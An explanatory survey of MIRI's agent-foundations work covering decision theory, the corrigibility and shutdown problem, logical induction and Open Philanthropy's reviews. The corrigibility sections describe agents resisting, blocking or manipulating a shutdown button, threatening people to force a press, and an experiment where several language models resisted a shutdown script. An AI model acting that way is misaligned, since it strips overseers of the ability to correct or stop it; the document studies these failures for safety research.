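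Yudkowsky and Soares use Newcomb's problem as their main example. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take a second box, which holds $1,000. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) takes both, since its choice cannot change what is already there, and averages $11,000. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) takes only the closed box and averages $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but one would expect both to give the same answer.

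EDT also recommends taking one box, but it differs from FDT when a correlation is merely statistical. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because whether it has the lesion doesn't depend on the output of its decision procedure.

Defenders of CDT object that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. They argue that one could also invent a predictor who rewards anyone who decides by picking the first option in alphabetical order, and that this wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards only the action she expects, however the agent chooses it. A defender of CDT can accept this and still say that,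 once the boxes are filled, taking both gets $1,000 more. The reply is stronger for someone designing an agent, because the designer chooses the program before anyone predicts what it will do. Even CDT then recommends building an agent that takes one box.

Ben Levinstein and Soares presented the theory in a leading philosophy journal in "Cheating Death in Damascus" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). The title refers to a story in which Death predicts which city a traveller will be in and waits there. A CDT agent that expects to be in one city always has a reason to prefer the other. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be waiting in whichever city it chooses. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals, so the main problem of the 2014 report was still open.

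### What a corrigible agent has to do

Better decisions make an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has, including a wrong one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, first issued as report 2014–6, ask how programmers could correct such an agent. It would normally have a reason to resist, because changing its goal would make it do less for the goal it has now. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention despite this incentive. At a minimum, it must:

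- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents

Soares and colleagues reject two simple solutions. Penalising deception would lead the agent to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty does not cover. They compare such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not help if the programmers were wrong about how it should resolve the uncertainty. An agent told to find out what gives people most "internal satisfaction" might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone trying to stop it from drugging people.

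"Corrigibility" makes the problem precise by reducing it to a shutdown button. The paper looks for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, with five properties. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent the press, give it no reason to cause the press, ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise let it pursue its normal goal.

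### The two-step model

The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, S, which rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses S if the programmers press the button and N if they don't.

Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. For a cost of 1 in normal operation, the agent can interfere and change the chance to 10% or 90%. What it does depends on the value of shutting down:

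| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent that values shutdown too little has an incentive to block the button, while one that values it too much tries to get the button pressed and might behave alarmingly so that the programmers do it. Removing both incentives requires the value of shutdown to closely match the value of continuing to operate. If the value of shutdown is fixed in advance, the two stop matching when the agent's prospects change. For example, winning the lottery gives the agent more to lose from shutdown, and a setback gives it less.

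### Utility indifference

The remedy, recalculating the utilities so that they match, goes back to Armstrong (2010). In *Utility indifference*, he imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that wanted to survive would try to take control of the explosives. Armstrong proposed adjusting its utility function so that it valued being blown up and surviving equally, which would give it no reason to try.

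In the shutdown model, the agent receives an extra amount f(a) if somebody presses the button, where a is its first action:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

If the button is not pressed, the agent's expected utility is E[N | not pressed, a], where E means the expected value. If it is pressed, the expected utility is E[S | pressed, a] + f(a). The S terms cancel, which leaves E[N | not pressed, a]. Both cases are worth the same, so the agent will not give up any utility just to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down if the button is pressed, because its second action can no longer affect f(a), and S rewards shutting down.

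The same cancellation means that the agent doesn't care how badly a shutdown goes. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. A version that obeys the button gives N = 9 and S = 0, while one that ignores it gives N = 10 and S = −1,000. If somebody presses the button, the correction is 9 for the first version and 1,010 for the second. The totals are then 9 and 10, so the agent prefers the machinery that nobody can stop. For the same reason, it would not spend a minute repairing a broken button.

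The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has an incentive to arrange for bad luck to trigger a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5, but the agent can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | not pressed] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. Armstrong had recommended tying the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability would stay constant, but the probability of a button press changes when people press it in response to events.

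Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem, which connects this report to the one on decision theory. They were less hopeful about successors, because an agent that acts exactly as N recommends until someone presses the button cannot also make sacrifices to keep the button working. They left open how much an agent should sacrifice, and what "shut down" should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

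### Later work on the shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, confirm that indifference is not enough, because it gives the agent no reason to preserve equipment used only in a shutdown, to avoid building successors that disobey, or to make sure people have the information they need to give the right instruction. They also analyse "causal indifference", a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. The agent plans for two worlds, one where someone from outside sets the button to "pressed" and one where someone sets it to "not pressed", and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. It then has a reason to build obedient successors and none to build the arm, but it still has no reason to keep people informed.

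Carey and Everitt prove that people are on average no worse off than a neutral baseline if the agent shuts down on request, ensures that people make the request when they should, and can be shut down without causing harm. The last condition excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. They give an algorithm that meets all three conditions, but applying it directly requires the true human utility function, and they note that programmers who had that would have much less need for a shutdown button.

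The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about the problem in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the first, which assumes six conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that it has no preference about interfering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the wider result as a trade-off in which qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

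Thorstad objects with the example of a dog that wants to eat something nasty but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. This explains why an agent would obey better than it explains why it would leave the shutdown button alone, since a dog that expects the command can still run out of earshot. To rule that out, the agent would have to care about not evading the command, which means rejecting the last of Thornley's conditions listed above.

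Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would prefer some outcomes to others when they involve shutdown at the same time, but have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. This differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it, while an agent with no preference between them may still have none. A small gain therefore doesn't give the agent a reason to move the shutdown time. It still needs a rule for choosing between options it cannot rank, and only some rules keep it from interfering with the shutdown button.

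Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, in "Shutdown-Seeking AI", instead drop the requirement that the agent not want to be shut down. They would make shutdown the agent's only final goal and let it reach that goal by doing useful work. If it became able to escape its developers' control, it would use that ability to turn itself off. The obvious danger, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that it would threaten people until they pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can deal with this.

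Work from 2025 mostly changes the form of the agent's goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can secure all five properties across a class of settings where the agent can replace its rewards with a much larger constant. His alternative adds up five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, weighted so that the task never outweighs the rest. In a one-step game, the best policy always waits for human approval, and Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create others, with a bounded chance of failure. But the result depends on scoring deference and truthfulness accurately, which he leaves to machine learning.

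*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a stricter ranking, because on an ordinary scale a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying. An absolute duty to shut down would need a penalty infinitely larger than any reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it has four of the five properties, and adds an extension for successors.

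### Has anyone solved the narrow problem?

In September 2025, LessWrong user Raemon posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces MIRI's account of the problem from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wrote that its workshops had produced no really good idea for an agent that lets people switch it between two goals. A commenter replied that utility indifference, with a known adjustment for the coin problem, fully solves this narrow task.

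The commenter's example was a man hurrying to Tower Bridge, who earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to make up for any difference in travel time. He has no reason to interfere with the button, but he also won't spend one extra minute on a route that would suit both destinations. This solves the problem of switching goals, but MIRI also wanted an agent that would preserve the button and install it in any machines it built, which an agent that doesn't prepare for a press will not do.

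Other commenters questioned the assumption that a capable agent must maximise expected utility, since people and language models often don't. Soares and colleagues had already suggested that a solution might require abandoning that assumption. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect. Introducing an October 2025 interview with Harms, Wilbin notes that essentially no experiments had followed.

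Experiments on language models have not settled the argument. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that a script would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the behaviour may therefore have come from conflicting instructions rather than a stable preference for continuing to run.

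"Corrigibility" now has a looser everyday meaning. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a blog post about Anthropic's Claude models, uses it for an AI's tendency to let people change its values. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but allows it to disagree openly and refuse tasks it finds wrong. Anthropic tries to instil this behaviour through training, without a utility function that could be checked against the five properties.

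## Logical induction and the outside review of the research

An agent that compares its possible actions, or checks a successor's code, has to judge what programs will do before it has time to run them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. The output may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which the person has not calculated. The person could work out the digit by thought alone, but not the result of the toss. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, one of the topics on MIRI's agenda.

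Mathematicians deal with logical uncertainty all the time. Number theorists have rules of thumb for guessing how often statements are true, but only for particular families of statements. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more faith in the twin prime conjecture, which is about primes that differ by two, but they had no general theory for working out how much more.

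### Why probability theory demands certainty

A basic rule of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes "not φ" certain and gives φ a probability of zero. A probability of 10% breaks the rules in both cases. The rules likewise require a probability of one for every statement that has a proof and zero for every statement that has a disproof, however long the proof or disproof is.

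The statistician I. J. Good discussed this problem in 1950. It also affects Bruno de Finetti's well-known defence of probability theory. De Finetti showed that people whose probabilities break the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone who has not worked out a digit of pi just by working it out first. To avoid every Dutch book, a person would already have to know every provable fact.

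One could apply the rule only to implications that somebody has proved, but this doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before a proof is found. A program can easily get provable statements right eventually by giving every statement a probability of zero and changing it to one when it finds a proof. Assigning reasonable probabilities in the meantime is hard.

### Two methods that would not combine

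MIRI's researchers first worked on statistical patterns. Report 2015–11, "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test", is named after Benford's law, the observation that about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. If a number is too large to compute, a reasoner with no better information should therefore assign a probability of about 30% to its first digit being a 1.

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (2016) studies prediction when answers may take a very long time to arrive. A standard method combines predictors, giving more weight to those with better records, but delays can make those records misleading. Suppose a single coin toss determines a long run of answers. If the coin lands heads, a predictor that always says "true" is right throughout the run, and the method comes to rely on it, although the next toss is just as likely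 to be tails. The paper's new algorithm instead tests predictors on questions spaced so that each answer arrives before the next question.

"Inductive Coherence", from the same year, is about assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships. For example, a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to no more than 100%, even before anyone can run the program.

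In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that neither 2016 paper was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the apparent incompatibility between the simple brute-force methods for learning statistical patterns and for respecting logical relationships. Attempts to combine the advantages of both methods led to logical induction.

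The new method replaced the panel of predictors with traders, who can see the combined probabilities and bet against any fault they find. Suppose that a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, a share in "not φ" pays $1 if φ is false, and the two together cost 80 cents. A trader can buy both and make 20 cents without knowing what φ means. Another trader might profit from a statistical pattern that the probabilities miss, so both kinds of error now appear as chances to make money.

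### The logical induction criterion

The setting is a market that runs for an unlimited number of days. By day n, a theorem prover has produced a finite list of theorems, Dₙ, for example every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ), between $0 and $1, for a share in each statement φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.

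A trader is a program that produces orders to buy and sell each day. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The size of its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop it from trading. A trader that shifts continuously from buying to selling must have a price at which it does neither.

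To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds". A world W labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On day n, the worlds that remain possible are those that label everything in Dₙ true. If Tᵢ stands for the trader's orders on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, its holdings in world W are worth

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all worlds still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader has a chance of unlimited profit at limited risk. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

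A trader can gain even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" can be proved, but neither φ nor ψ can be proved alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, the shares are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with that list.

### A trader that bets on pi

Consider a sequence of statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7," where n grows so fast that by the fourth statement it is too large to write out in full. Suppose one in ten of these digits is a 7 and no efficient method can pick out a group of them with a different share of 7s, but the market keeps pricing the statements at 6 cents.

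A trader can buy a full share whenever the price is 7 cents or less, less and less as the price rises from there to 8.5 cents, and nothing above that. After it has bought 100 shares and the theorem prover has settled them all, it has spent $6 and received about $10. It can repeat this forever, so its profit has no upper limit.

The trader also has to limit its risk. If it bought a share every day, it could build up an enormous number of bets before the first digit was known, so it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. It may still lose some money on an unlucky early run, but its losses are limited because the frequency of 7s settles at one in ten.

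This trader exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor. If the price were stuck at 15 cents, a similar trader could profit by selling. In a logical inductor, the price for the nth statement on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. The price of any one statement moves to $0 or $1 after the theorem prover determines the digit.

### Building a market that no trader can exploit

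Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists every efficient trader, by pairing every program with every possible time limit of the permitted kind and cutting off programs that exceed their limit. On day n it uses the first n traders on the list.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some world that is still possible.
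3. It pools all the copies into one large trader, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the pool can never lose more than $2 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the pool could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit.
4. It searches for prices at which the pool's orders for day n would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

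The last step depends on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Each point of the cube is a list of prices. The map raises the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the pool buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point.

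The pool gains at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of no more than $1. Therefore, neither the pool nor any trader in it exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that they and earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have only two, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and then proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something general about reasoning, although some of the ten hold only in the long run.

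One result is that every price approaches a fixed value. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These final values also obey the laws of probability.

More usefully, a logical inductor can assign high probabilities to true statements before the theorem prover proves them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program proves it for a single input, but this may take longer and longer as the inputs grow. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 100% as n grows, however long the program would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures, which often came without proofs, after checking enough of them.

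A logical inductor can also form accurate beliefs about itself. The probability it assigns on day n to the statement "this statement has a probability below 80% on day n" approaches 80% as n grows. Traders would buy if the probability were noticeably lower, since the statement would be true, and sell if it were noticeably higher, since the statement would be false.

Self-trust is the property of logical inductors closest to the tiling work. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95% now. Löb's theorem rules out the comparable principle for proofs. The probabilistic version avoids the paradox because its cutoff is slightly gradual, so a logical inductor can still distrust its later opinion of a statement about that very opinion. Self-trust covers only future beliefs, and an agent that builds a successor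 must also trust the successor's choices.

### The limits of the result

Most of these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and in general nobody can calculate when. Suppose a program could give, for any statement and any probability below 100%, a date by which the price must have passed that level if the statement is provable. One could then search for a proof while checking whether the price had failed to pass any level by its date. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement stays below some level short of 100%. This would be a general test for provability, which cannot exist, so the program cannot exist either.

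The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can carry out but resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggested trying a small set of very fast traders in a narrow field, with approximate prices, and left open whether this would work.

A logical inductor cannot be directed to focus on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals from the decision theory reports, because it is not guaranteed to assign sensible probabilities to those counterfactuals.

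Some of the limits apply to any computable method. Sawin and Demski's result from the July 2013 workshop shows that no such method can simultaneously avoid unfounded certainty, be even weakly coherent in the limit, and become certain of every true generalisation as it checks more cases. Logical induction does not achieve the last of these. If a program never halts but nobody can prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain that the program will run forever, though it does learn not to expect the program to halt within any computable length of time.

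### Reception and later work

MIRI announced the result in *New paper* on 12 September 2016, and mathematicians outside MIRI discussed it online as a possible standard for judging guesses about unproved statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at TARK, a meeting on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

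Later theorists have treated logical induction as a starting point. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. The paper points out that a simpler market, which paid out only when someone proved a statement, would measure the chance of a proof rather than the chance that the statement is true. Logical induction values shares in possible worlds, so it can give sensible probabilities to statements that nobody can prove or disprove. Demski and colleagues also hope to build on it in their work on trust.

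### The Open Philanthropy review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much money to give it. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for the review. Four were about logical uncertainty: "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence", Vadim Kosoy's unfinished paper "Optimal Predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the HOL theorem prover.

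Four technical advisers took part in the review: Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei were the two researchers who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

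Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might be expected to produce about as much as all five results in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

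The HOL paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet applied the method to an actual self-updating program. The advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem it addressed.

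The harsh comparison with a student applies to only part of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so it did not review "Tiling Agents" or "Corrigibility". Logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result, had no outside reviewer because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of its own judgement. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for drawing attention to the alignment problem early, and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

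### Soares's reply and Dewey's assessment

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. Before the review, he had predicted that most outside reviewers would be lukewarm, and he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review. One reviewer found gaps in the proofs of "Asymptotic Convergence", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Another adviser would have preferred research on specific faults in existing learning systems, such as a known tendency to overestimate rewards. Soares agreed this was worth doing but expected other researchers to do it anyway.

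He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was more pessimistic about this than the advisers, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. He did not expect such systems to be based on logic, but he argued that if their rules of thumb approximated a method that could not work, the approximation probably would not work well either.

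In comments attached to the reply, Yudkowsky said he expected the ideas that eventually proved useful to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If so, technical difficulty is a poor measure of the work, and outsiders have little to judge it by until someone uses it. Soares hoped that a record of solved or unsolved problems would make it easier to judge.

In 2017, Dewey published a personal assessment of highly reliable agent design as a whole. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he allowed for other approaches. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted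 MIRI's work to continue at roughly the same size, because few others would do it and it might prove more important than it looked.

### A larger grant and the question of deep learning

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field. But most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research. The review strengthened the case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, but did not show that it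 probably was.

The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and this scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

This makes it more important to connect the theory to neural networks, though it doesn't refute Soares, who had not expected advanced AI to be based on logic. In 2017 Dewey knew of no case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He said that attempts to use such a theory this way were the most likely thing to make him more optimistic.
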